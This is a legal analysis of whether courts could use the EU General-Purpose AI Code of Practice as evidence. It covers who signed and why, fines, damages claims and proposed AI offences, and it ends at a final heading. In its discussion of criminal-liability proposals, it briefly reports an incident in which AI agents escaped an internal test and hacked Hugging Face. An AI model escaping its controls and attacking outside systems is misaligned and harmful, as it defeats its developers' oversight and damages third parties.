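# The EU AI Code of Practice as Evidence in Court: Companies That Signed, Signed in Part, or Refused

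## What is the EU Code of Practice, and who signed, part-signed or refused?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can handle many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025 to accompany a binding law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Code gives these companies a ready-made way to show that they comply with the Act. The Act calls a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market a "provider". Every provider must obey the Act, whether or not it signs the Code.

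Most of the large Western providers signed the Code. xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Meta refused to sign any. Those choices could come up in court. Suppose a model helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the company that built the model. A judge deciding whether the company's safety procedures were adequate would have to decide how much weight to give its signature, partial signature or refusal, and whether a refusal can in itself count as evidence that the procedures fell short. The answers depend a good deal on what a company takes on by signing and why some companies declined.

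### Who wrote the Code

Article 56 of the AI Act provides for codes of practice, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, organised this one. In July 2024 it invited interested parties to take part. According to the European Commission, they met in a plenary with four working groups, led by chairs and vice-chairs whom the AI Office had picked from independent experts, and could comment on each draft in the meetings or in writing within two weeks. Thirteen experts drafted the code, and more than 1,000 stakeholders gave input, including model providers, small businesses, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, as the European Commission reported in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

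The Code went through three drafts before the final text, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #26* by the law firm Freshfields. The final version was due in May 2025 but came out two months late. By then, technology businesses were pressing the Commission to postpone the Act itself, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission declined, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025.

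Nine of the thirteen experts worked on the safety and security chapter. Its chairs were Matthias Samwald, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Independent experts chosen by a regulator wrote the Code, and companies could only comment on it. The Code is therefore weaker evidence of what companies ordinarily do than a code written by the industry, which records what its members already regard as good practice. It is perhaps better evidence of what a regulator could reasonably expect of AI companies.

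### What signatories promise

The final text has 40 measures, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). Eight are in the transparency and copyright chapters, which apply to every provider, and the other 32 are in the safety and security chapter.

Under the transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard Model Documentation Form for each model, covering its licence, size, architecture, intended uses and training data, and the energy and computing power that went into it. The company keeps this documentation for ten years after release. It must give firms that build products on the model the information they need within 14 days of a request, unless it has a legitimate reason for delay. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. The copyright chapter commits a signatory to a written copyright policy. Its web crawlers, which collect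 pages for training, may not get around paywalls and must respect machine-readable opt-outs from site owners. The company also takes technical steps against infringing output and gives rightsholders a contact for complaints, as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, explains in *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The safety and security chapter would help a judge in the hospital case much more than any of that. It applies only to models with systemic risk, the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers have extra duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. When the Code came out, a model was legally presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs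 wrote that they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

Signatories must always assess four risks: that a model helps people make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; that humans lose control of it; that it enables large-scale cyber-attacks; and that someone uses it to manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

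To get to that point, a company first needs a written Safety and Security Framework. It describes how the company tests its models during development, what level of risk it accepts, which safeguards it will add as models reach each higher tier of risk, who inside the company is responsible, and when the company expects to reach the next tier. The company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing the Framework. At least once a year after a launch, it checks whether the Framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it, and records any departures and the reasons for them.

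The company must send the AI Office a Model Report for each model by the time it launches. A company acting in good faith may send an interim version by then and the rest up to 15 business days later. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include its test results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can form its own view. The company must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

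Qualified outside evaluators must test the model in addition to the company's own testing, and they must have adequate access and time. A company may skip outside testing only if the new model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

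These procedures are demanding, but the company sets most of the limits itself. It writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and defines its own risk tiers, and many of the measures depend on terms like "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art". Two signatories could both follow the chapter, satisfy the AI Office, and still have safeguards of quite different strength. A court will usually learn more from a company's Framework and Model Reports than from the fact that it signed.

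*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. It also recognizes that a provider might reach equal or better safety by other, more efficient means, and states that such methods would deserve credit as an advance in the state of the art.

### July and August 2025

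The French company Mistral AI was the first leading developer to commit to the code. OpenAI followed on 11 July, the day after the code was published, according to *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) from the regulatory news service MLex.

On 17 July the AI Office invited all providers to sign the Code and published a form, which must be signed by someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers who sign "signal their intent to adhere" to the Code. The Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that signatories may need time to put every measure in place, including the cybersecurity ones. A signature from the summer of 2025 therefore does not prove that the company had the measures in place that summer.

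Also on 17 July, the Commission confirmed that companies could choose which chapters to adopt. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers told they can opt out* that companies omitting a chapter could not rely on the code to show compliance with the matching part of the Act.

Meta announced its refusal the next day. Anthropic said on 21 July that it intended to sign (CADE, *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Google said on 30 July that it would sign in full (MLex, *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models*, 2025). On 31 July xAI announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter, but it did not answer a question from Reuters about the other two chapters (Shah, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025).

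On 1 August the Commission issued its formal opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act (CADE, *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The opinion made the Code an official but non-binding route to compliance. The same day the Commission released a first list of about 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and the German firm Aleph Alpha. The list confirmed that xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter (Kroet, 2025, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*).

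The US administration objected and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). If there is some truth in that accusation, a signature is weaker evidence, since a company that signs to stay on good terms with its regulator has not shown much about its attitude to safety.

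### The list since then

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* carries the official list of signatories. It had 28 names plus xAI in April 2026 and 21 plus xAI by 9 September 2026. Eight small firms, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had been added. Every large developer on the April list remained, and xAI had still signed only one chapter. Meta was on neither list.

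The Commission gave no reason for the eight departures on that page. Signatories may withdraw at any time, so the eight may have withdrawn, but the page alone is not enough to establish that. According to its FAQ, the Commission publishes a signature only with the company's consent, so in principle a company could sign and never appear on the list. A lawyer who needs to prove that a company had or had not signed on a particular day should ask for the signed form or for confirmation from the AI Office, rather than rely on a copy of the web page.

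### Four groups, and the reasons they gave

A full signatory is a provider that signed every chapter that applies to it. All 21 companies on the September list are full signatories, since the Commission records an opt-out only for xAI. But the safety and security chapter may not apply to a small provider. A company with no plans for a model with systemic risk can still choose to sign that chapter, and the list does not show which companies did. If the chairs are right that 5 to 15 providers have such a model, at least six of the 21 do not. A judge in a case about safety would need to know which chapters a company signed and which of its models they cover.

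The big companies that signed varied in their enthusiasm. Anthropic wrote that the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, and that its mandatory frameworks build on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's existing rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It also asked for flexibility, because companies are still working out how best to assess these risks. OpenAI made its signature conditional on approval of the text by the AI Board, which represents the member states, and called for rules that small European firms could follow easily. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* says that signing reinforces safety measures the company had already pioneered, and points to its published Preparedness Framework and the reports it issues with major models. By their own accounts, both companies had something like the Code's central document before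 the Code existed. A court may therefore learn more from their signatures about what they were already doing than about what the Code changed.

Google signed the whole Code, though it was the most reluctant of these signatories, at least in public. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* lists concerns about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow down approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets.

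xAI is the only known partial signatory, a provider that signed some chapters and left out others that apply to it. Its statement on X began with the words "xAI supports AI safety". It went on to describe other parts of the Act and the Code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions as a clear "over-reach", as Shah reported. xAI and Google thus had a similar complaint about copyright, and only xAI acted on it by leaving the chapter out. Nothing in xAI's statement is an objection to the safety measures.

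Meta is the one prominent provider that publicly declined to sign any chapter. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He argued that the Code brought "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also sided with European companies that had criticised the rules, and predicted that this over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe", according to Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*.

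These are objections to regulation, and in the passages the press quoted, Kaplan did not single out any measure, on safety or anything else. A court would therefore have to guess which parts of the Code Meta could not accept. The Commission had confirmed the day before that providers could sign single chapters, so Meta could have signed only one, as xAI did two weeks later. Its decision not to may mean that it objected to the safety chapter too. It may equally mean that Meta saw the whole Code as a bad precedent and did not want to sign any part of it, whatever its own safety practices. Meta's objection seems to be specific to this Code, since the European Commission lists it among the signatories of a separate voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, which opened for signature in 2026.

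The last group is providers that have not signed and have given no public reason, including the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists them among the companies that had not signed by early 2026, and they are not on the September list. A court can test Kaplan's reasons against Meta's conduct, but a silent company has given no reasons to test. Its silence could mean, for example, that it has a considered objection, plans to prove compliance some other way, or never gave the Code much thought.

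## In which cases would a court weigh the Code, and who must prove what?

The hospital's lawsuit is only one way for a company's choice about the Code to come before a judge. The Commission might fine the company, which could then challenge the fine in the EU courts. A prosecutor might charge the company with a crime. The rules of proof and the legal standing of the Code differ a great deal between these cases.

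As of early December 2026, no court appears to have cited the Code in a judgment. The closest European cases are about copyright. According to a 2026 review by the Israeli law firm Herzog, an appeal is under way in Munich in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music rights society, and the EU's Court of Justice has yet to decide *Like Company v Google*, its first major case on copyright and AI training. A German court has also ruled against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. Herzog reads that ruling as confirmation that complying with regulation does not protect a developer from a copyright claim. On that view, a company could follow the Code's copyright chapter fully and still lose a copyright case. Any prediction of how much weight courts will give the safety chapter has to start from the ordinary rules of proof.

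### A Commission fine

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the AI Act, even if nobody was harmed. Releasing a model with systemic risk without properly assessing the risks is itself a breach, so a dispute over a fine could depend directly on whether the company's procedures were adequate.

The European Commission must prove the breach. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply, according to the fining provision, *Article 101*, on the Commission's website. If the company challenges the fine in court, the judges can cancel, reduce or increase it.

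Article 101 sets no standard of proof. Competition law is probably the best guide, since the Commission has fined companies under it for decades. In those cases the Commission must prove the infringement, and the EU courts give the company the benefit of any doubt.

A provider that does not follow the Code must still show the AI Office another adequate means of complying with the Act. The Commission can fine a company separately for ignoring a request for documents or answering it misleadingly.

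The Code does not bind the EU judges, who interpret the Act for themselves. But it would carry more weight here than in any other kind of case, because the Commission approved it and must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

### A claim for damages

A fine would not compensate the hospital. To recover its losses, it would probably have to sue for negligence or the equivalent in its own country's law. It would need to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. In England and the United States, it would have to show that each was more likely than not, a standard that English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. In many continental countries, the judge must be firmly convinced, a harder standard to meet.

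American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the statute is meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. They also consider whether a company followed safety-oriented industry standards, according to the legal website Lawfare. The Code does not fit either category well. An American judge is unlikely to give a European regulation the force of a domestic statute, let alone a voluntary code written under that regulation. The Code is also not an industry standard in the usual sense, given who wrote it.

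An American or British court would treat the Code as a fact like any other. The hospital's lawyers could use it to argue that certain precautions were well known by July 2025 and that the company's main competitors had promised to take them. The company's lawyers could answer that the Code was a political document from a foreign regulator.

In EU countries, by contrast, the AI Act is binding law. A judge in Paris could find that the company had broken Article 55 and might treat that as fault under French law. A departure from the Code would not be enough to establish a breach of the Act, since the Code allows for other methods.

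The other route to damages is product liability under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985 and expressly covers software. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

The Directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products, including every model already on sale in early December 2026, at least until an update changes a model enough for lawyers to argue that it is a new product. Claimants in a country that misses the deadline may face a delay, because individuals generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

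The hospital could not claim for its own losses under the Directive, because only natural persons have a right to compensation and damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes does not count. A patient injured because the attack shut down the hospital's equipment could claim, and so could a body that had legally taken over the patient's rights. The criminals' involvement would not reduce the company's liability to the patient if a defect in the model also caused the injury.

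The patient starts with the burden of proof, but the Directive eases it in several ways. First, a patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For a signatory, that could include its Safety and Security Framework and its Model Reports. Then the court must presume that the model was defective in any of these situations:

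- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has;
- the patient shows that the model breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk in question;
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. Even after disclosure, a patient may find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, for instance because the technology is so complex. The court must then presume whichever of the two the patient has shown to be likely, or both. The company can rebut all these presumptions. The EU's Court of Justice had already moved some way in this direction for older products. In a 2017 vaccine case, *Sanofi Pasteur*, it allowed national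 courts to infer defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence without scientific consensus, as Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains.

The Code would matter less in a product liability case than in a negligence case, because the court is judging the model and not the company's procedures. Ignoring a measure in the Code does not trigger the presumption that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements, because the Code is voluntary. Breaching Article 55 of the Act might, although a company could dispute whether the Act's duties on providers are "product safety requirements". Signing the Code would not be a defence either, because the Directive's defence for defects that result from complying with legal requirements does not cover voluntary commitments.

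The Code could help with one other defence. A company is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes this defence. Careful testing by qualified outside evaluators would be useful evidence of this but would not be conclusive, because the court would ask whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not just whether the company or its evaluators did.

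### A criminal prosecution

Britain's failure-to-prevent offences offer the clearest example of a trial about a company's procedures. A company commits one of these crimes when somebody acting for it does a particular wrong, unless the company had good enough procedures to prevent it. There are three, covering bribery (2010), facilitating tax evasion (2017) and fraud (2023) (Latham & Watkins, *Comparison of UK “Failure to Prevent” Offences*, 2024).

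The fraud offence came into force on 1 September 2025. It applies only to large organisations, meaning those with at least two of the following: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The other two offences cover companies of every size.

In a fraud case, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that an employee, agent, subsidiary or other person providing services for the company committed fraud, and intended to benefit the company or its clients. It does not have to show that any manager knew, and the individual does not have to be prosecuted. Once the prosecution has proved the fraud and the intent, the company is guilty unless it proves a defence under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*: that it had the fraud prevention procedures it was reasonable to expect in all the circumstances,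 or that it was not reasonable to expect any.

According to the Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), the company only has to prove this on the balance of probabilities. The same standard of proof applies to the bribery offence, but there the procedures must be "adequate" rather than "reasonable".

The Home Office describes its own guidance as advisory and accepts that only a court can decide whether a company's procedures were reasonable. It gives industry guidance no higher status. An EU code for AI developers would be even further removed from official British guidance, and a British court could give it whatever weight the facts justified.

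None of the three offences would cover the attack on the hospital. The criminals were using the company's model, not providing services on its behalf, and the model itself is not legally an employee or agent. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) warns that a company's own use of AI may increase its exposure to the fraud offence, but the Code deals with the development of models and would have little relevance to such a case.

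### Proposals for an AI offence

Neither the UK nor the US has enacted a failure-to-prevent offence for AI harm. The closest proposal is Darryl Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). Slabe, a former lawyer, was responding to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He argues that no existing crime squarely fits what happened, because an AI is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind.

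Under Slabe's proposal, which copies the structure of section 199, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant company had developed and deployed it. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could then avoid conviction only by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe puts this burden on the company because it has the evidence.

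Slabe also discusses two alternatives under which the Code would have almost no bearing on liability. Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own, as American law does with employees' conduct, so the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. Gabriel Weil would make frontier developers pay for the damage their systems cause, however careful they had been. A court has a reason to examine a company's choice about the Code only if the law gives some credit for care.

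The British Parliament has considered a cruder approach. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain kinds of harmful content. The proposal would have required companies to assess and address the risks before release, with up to five years in prison for offenders, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). MPs rejected it in April, as Figueiredo reported in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026). The government wanted to regulate chatbots under the Online Safety Act instead, and a minister defended that approach in the Lords, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

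Pressure for legislation has grown since then. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI Bill with strong sanctions. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed five approaches that may be necessary, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Such a duty need not be criminal, and who has to prove a breach would depend on the drafting. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced four principles for AI safety, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The principles were human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good, and did not include a new offence.

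### Failing to prove good procedures is different from proof of bad ones

Suppose a company refuses to sign the Code, tests its models thoroughly and keeps almost no records of the tests. If the hospital sues for negligence, it loses because it has no evidence of carelessness and the judge cannot tell whether the company was careful. If Slabe's offence were law and a prosecutor brought a case on the same facts, the jury could not tell either, but the company would lose because it has no records to show that it was careful. The conviction would not show that its testing was poor, let alone that companies refuse to sign because their testing is poor.

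Who must prove the point matters most in criminal cases. Suppose the jury thinks there is a 40% chance that the company's procedures were reasonable. If the company has to prove that they were, it needs more than 50%, so the jury should convict. If the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were not, 60% is far too low, so the jury should acquit. In an ordinary English or American civil case, the standard is more than 50% whichever side has the burden, so the burden mainly decides cases where the evidence is too thin to persuade the judge either way.

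Slabe writes that a lab which takes safety seriously enough would have little to worry about under his offence, but this is true only if the lab can prove that it did so. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, argues that thorough documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. Such documentation would probably be a signatory's main advantage in a trial of this kind. If it has done what it promised, it already has a Framework, Model Reports and a record of departures from its own rules, most of them written before anything went wrong. A company that refused to sign could have equally good documents, but it would have to produce them without the Code's requirements to prompt it.

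Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a defect if the company does not disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that never wrote a test report has none at its disposal, so the presumption does not seem to apply. The patient would instead have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty and show that a defect was likely. This is rather perverse, since a company that kept no records would be better placed than one that kept records and withheld them.

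Evidence of fault would hurt the company whichever side had the burden of proof. Suppose the hospital's lawyers found an email in which an executive explained that the company could not sign the Code because its latest model would fail the outside tests. A Commission official, a civil judge and a jury would all have good reason to take the email seriously, because it makes it more likely that the company's procedures were inadequate.

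Without such an email, a refusal is much harder to use as evidence of fault. It counts only if companies with poor procedures are more likely to refuse than companies with good ones. The hospital, suing for negligence, would have to persuade the judge that they are. A prosecutor in a failure-to-prevent case might never have to argue this, because the company could lose by failing to prove its defence.

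## What does the AI Act promise a company that signs?

The AI Act itself gives signatories very little. Most of what they gain comes from the Commission's promises about how it will enforce the Act. This matters in court because what a judge can infer from a refusal depends partly on what the company turned down. If the Act gave signatories a large legal advantage, a company would need a strong reason to refuse it, and a judge could fairly ask what the reason was.

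The articles on codes of practice refer to providers that "rely on" a code or "adhere" to one, not to providers that sign one. Article 53(4) covers the duties of every provider, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Article 55(2) covers the extra duties for models with systemic risk, which are to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The two paragraphs are worded almost identically, as the European Commission's *Article 53* and the full text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) show. Under both, a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a standard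 must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, follow the same pattern. Recital 117 describes codes as a "central tool" for complying with the rules on general-purpose models, but reserves the presumption of conformity for standards.

### Relying on a code is weaker than a presumption

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that Europe's standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that anyone who complies with it also meets the legal requirements it covers. Public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity, according to the Commission's FAQ. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that the company still has to obey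 the law. But the company can point to a shared method that officials have already checked, instead of justifying every detail of its own method.

Suppose the Commission investigates whether the company in the hospital case properly tested its model's ability to help with cyber-attacks. If a harmonised standard set out the necessary tests and the company had run them all, the Commission would have to show that the testing still fell short of Article 55. If the evidence was inconclusive, the company would win. If the company had followed the Code instead, it could submit its Model Report and the outside evaluators' findings, and the Commission would weigh them with the other evidence, but the Act would not require the Commission to presume that the company had complied.

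The AI Act gives a presumption of conformity to companies that follow harmonised standards or, under Article 41(3), "common specifications", which are technical rules the Commission can adopt itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Both presumptions expressly cover general-purpose models as well as other AI. The Act gives no such presumption to companies that follow a code. The Commission's FAQ is right about codes, but its description of the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards" leaves out common specifications.

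However, signing the Code does not create a presumption of compliance, though this is a common misconception. The Wikipedia article on the Code, in the copy on Kris Yotam's wiki, says regulators "will assume" that providers following the Code meet the corresponding requirements. That claim is limited to companies that follow the Code, rather than everyone who signs it, but it still goes too far. Commission guidance from July 2025 ruled out a "presumption of conformity with the AI Act" for signatories, as PYMNTS, a payments and technology news service, reported at the time. A year later, the EU's legislators wrote in recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital is not binding in itself, but this one agrees with the articles, so a lawyer would find it hard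 to argue for a presumption against both.

### The size of a fine

The only benefit the Act gives a company for its commitments is that the Commission must take them into account when it sets a fine. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission's duty also covers commitments that a company offers during an investigation, which the Commission can make binding by a formal decision.

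Article 101 does not require the commitments to reduce the fine, although the Commission has treated them as a possible reason to do so. They matter only after the Commission has found a breach, so they have no bearing on whether the company's procedures were adequate. But having them considered is the one advantage that a signatory could ask a court to enforce directly. If the Commission ignored the company's commitments when setting a fine, the EU's judges could correct it.

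### The Commission's opinion of the Code

The Commission found the Code adequate in its opinion C(2025) 5361, and the AI Board agreed the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Commission noted that the Code has no formal key performance indicators, although Article 56(4) provides for them "as appropriate". It considered the reporting commitments adequate for the time being, according to a summary by CADE, a project that follows digital policy. The Commission can reassess the Code later.

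The missing indicators could matter in court because the Code has no scores or thresholds against which a judge could check a company's test results. The Commission decided that a company could meet Article 55 by following the Code, but it did not decide how strict the company's own limits had to be, and it did not look at any company's procedures. Its opinion came out the day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so the Commission had no record of compliance to examine.

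### What is an "approved" code?

When the Commission issued its opinion, it chose not to use a stronger power. Under the original Article 56(6), after the AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code was adequate, the Commission could "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union". It would do this through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts with a committee of member states.

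Lawyers never agreed on what general validity would have added. On the strongest reading, it would have made the Code the only accepted way to show compliance. Meta would then have had to follow the Code whether or not it had signed, and failing to do so would have been close to proof of a breach. On a more cautious reading, it would have made the Code officially available to every provider in the EU, but providers could still have shown compliance in other ways.

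The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, deleted this power. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses a code's adequacy itself, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The legislators reasoned that a tool with such limited legal effect did not need formal approval. The deletion helps a company that refused to sign in one respect, because the Code is now clearly one method among several, and no Commission decision can make it compulsory under Article 56(6).

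Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still contain the word "approved". Under them, providers that neither adhere to "an approved code of practice" nor comply with a standard must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. If "approved" means approved by an implementing act, no code qualifies now or can in future. Anthropic and Meta would then be in the same position, since each would have to show some other means of compliance.

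There is some basis for this. The old Article 56(6) used "assess" and "approve" for two different steps, and for a time one of the Commission's FAQs suggested that the Code would become a means of demonstrating compliance once the Commission had approved it by implementing act. A company in a dispute about the period before 27 July 2026 could cite both.

"Approved" probably means "assessed as adequate". The sentence that lets providers rely on codes refers only to codes "within the meaning of Article 56", without the word "approved". In recital 41, the legislators wrote that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a data protection authority approves a code of conduct, and the Commission may later, as a separate step, give it general validity across the EU. Judges also prefer an interpretation that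 gives a provision some effect, and the narrow reading would make the reference to approved codes meaningless.

Inconsistent drafting makes the judges' job harder. Recital 41 cites Article 54(2) where it must mean Article 55(2), since Article 54 is about the representatives that foreign providers appoint in the EU. Article 56(9) still refers to an assessment by the AI Office that Article 56(6) now gives to the Commission, though this should make little difference because the AI Office is part of the Commission. The Commission has treated a finding of adequacy as enough. It used the same procedure for the separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which it found adequate on 8 July 2026, a day before the AI Board did, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

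### The Commission's promises to signatories

Section 5.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) sets out how the Commission will treat signatories. If a provider adheres to a code that officials have found adequate, the Commission will focus on checking that it follows the code. The provider will also receive "increased trust", and the Commission may count the commitments it has carried out in its favour when setting a fine. A provider loses these benefits for any chapter it leaves out, and companies that do not adhere at all may receive more requests for information.

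"Increased trust" has no legal definition, but in practice it probably means fewer questions and less paperwork. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to keep the application of the Code consistent. There they can regularly find out how the regulator understands the vaguer measures. The European Commission says that following the Code gives companies more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that the Code does not provide legal certainty. They can both be right, because a company that follows the Code knows which questions the regulator will ask but not whether it will accept the answers.

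In a Q&A on the Code, the European Commission also said that if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would assume good faith and would not accuse them of breaking the Act. This leniency lasted until 2 August 2026, when the Commission began enforcing the rules with fines. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

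This limits what a signatory can prove from the AI Office's behaviour during that year. If the company in the hospital case told the judge that the AI Office never complained about its testing in early 2026, the judge should give this almost no weight. The AI Office had already announced that it would not blame signatories for gaps, so it would have been just as likely not to complain if the testing was poor.

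### Is the practical effect nearly the same?

There is a good argument that the lack of a formal presumption hardly matters. Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so no other regulator can take a stricter view of the Code. The Commission has already found the Code adequate and has promised to focus on whether signatories follow it. The main question is therefore whether the company did what the document required, just as it would be under a harmonised standard. To impose a fine, the Commission has to prove the breach with or without a presumption.

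EU case law strengthens the argument. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a pipe cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines on how it will treat a type of case. If it departs from them, it may breach the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations. A signatory that had followed the Code in full could cite this ruling if the Commission suddenly treated the Code as irrelevant. The signatory would also have a strong answer to a charge of negligence, because it had used a method that the regulator had officially found adequate. That matters because Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches.

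The argument is convincing for a company that can prove it followed the Code and whose only opponent is the Commission. It is weaker if either condition fails. Many of the Code's measures are loosely worded, so the Commission could accept that a company had a testing programme but conclude that it was not good enough to count as adherence. The Commission can also revise its guidelines or its opinion of the Code, and a company could not expect the old version to protect its later conduct.

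A presumption in the Act would also apply in courts across the EU, whereas the Commission's promises concern only its own enforcement. In the hospital's lawsuit, a Paris judge deciding whether the company broke Article 55 would have to apply a presumption based on a harmonised standard, but would not have to share the Commission's trust in signatories. The hospital would usually have the burden of proof either way, so the presumption would mainly affect how much evidence it needed. A plausible expert report criticising the company's tests might not be enough if the company had followed a standard, but it might persuade the judge if the company had followed the Code instead and could not explain its choices.

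The difference between a presumption and the Code would be greatest where the company has to prove its own compliance. If an EU country adopted an offence like the one Slabe proposes and accepted compliance with the AI Act as a defence, a presumption would spare the company much of the work of proving it, while the Code would only help the company organise its evidence.

### Does any of this bind a judge?

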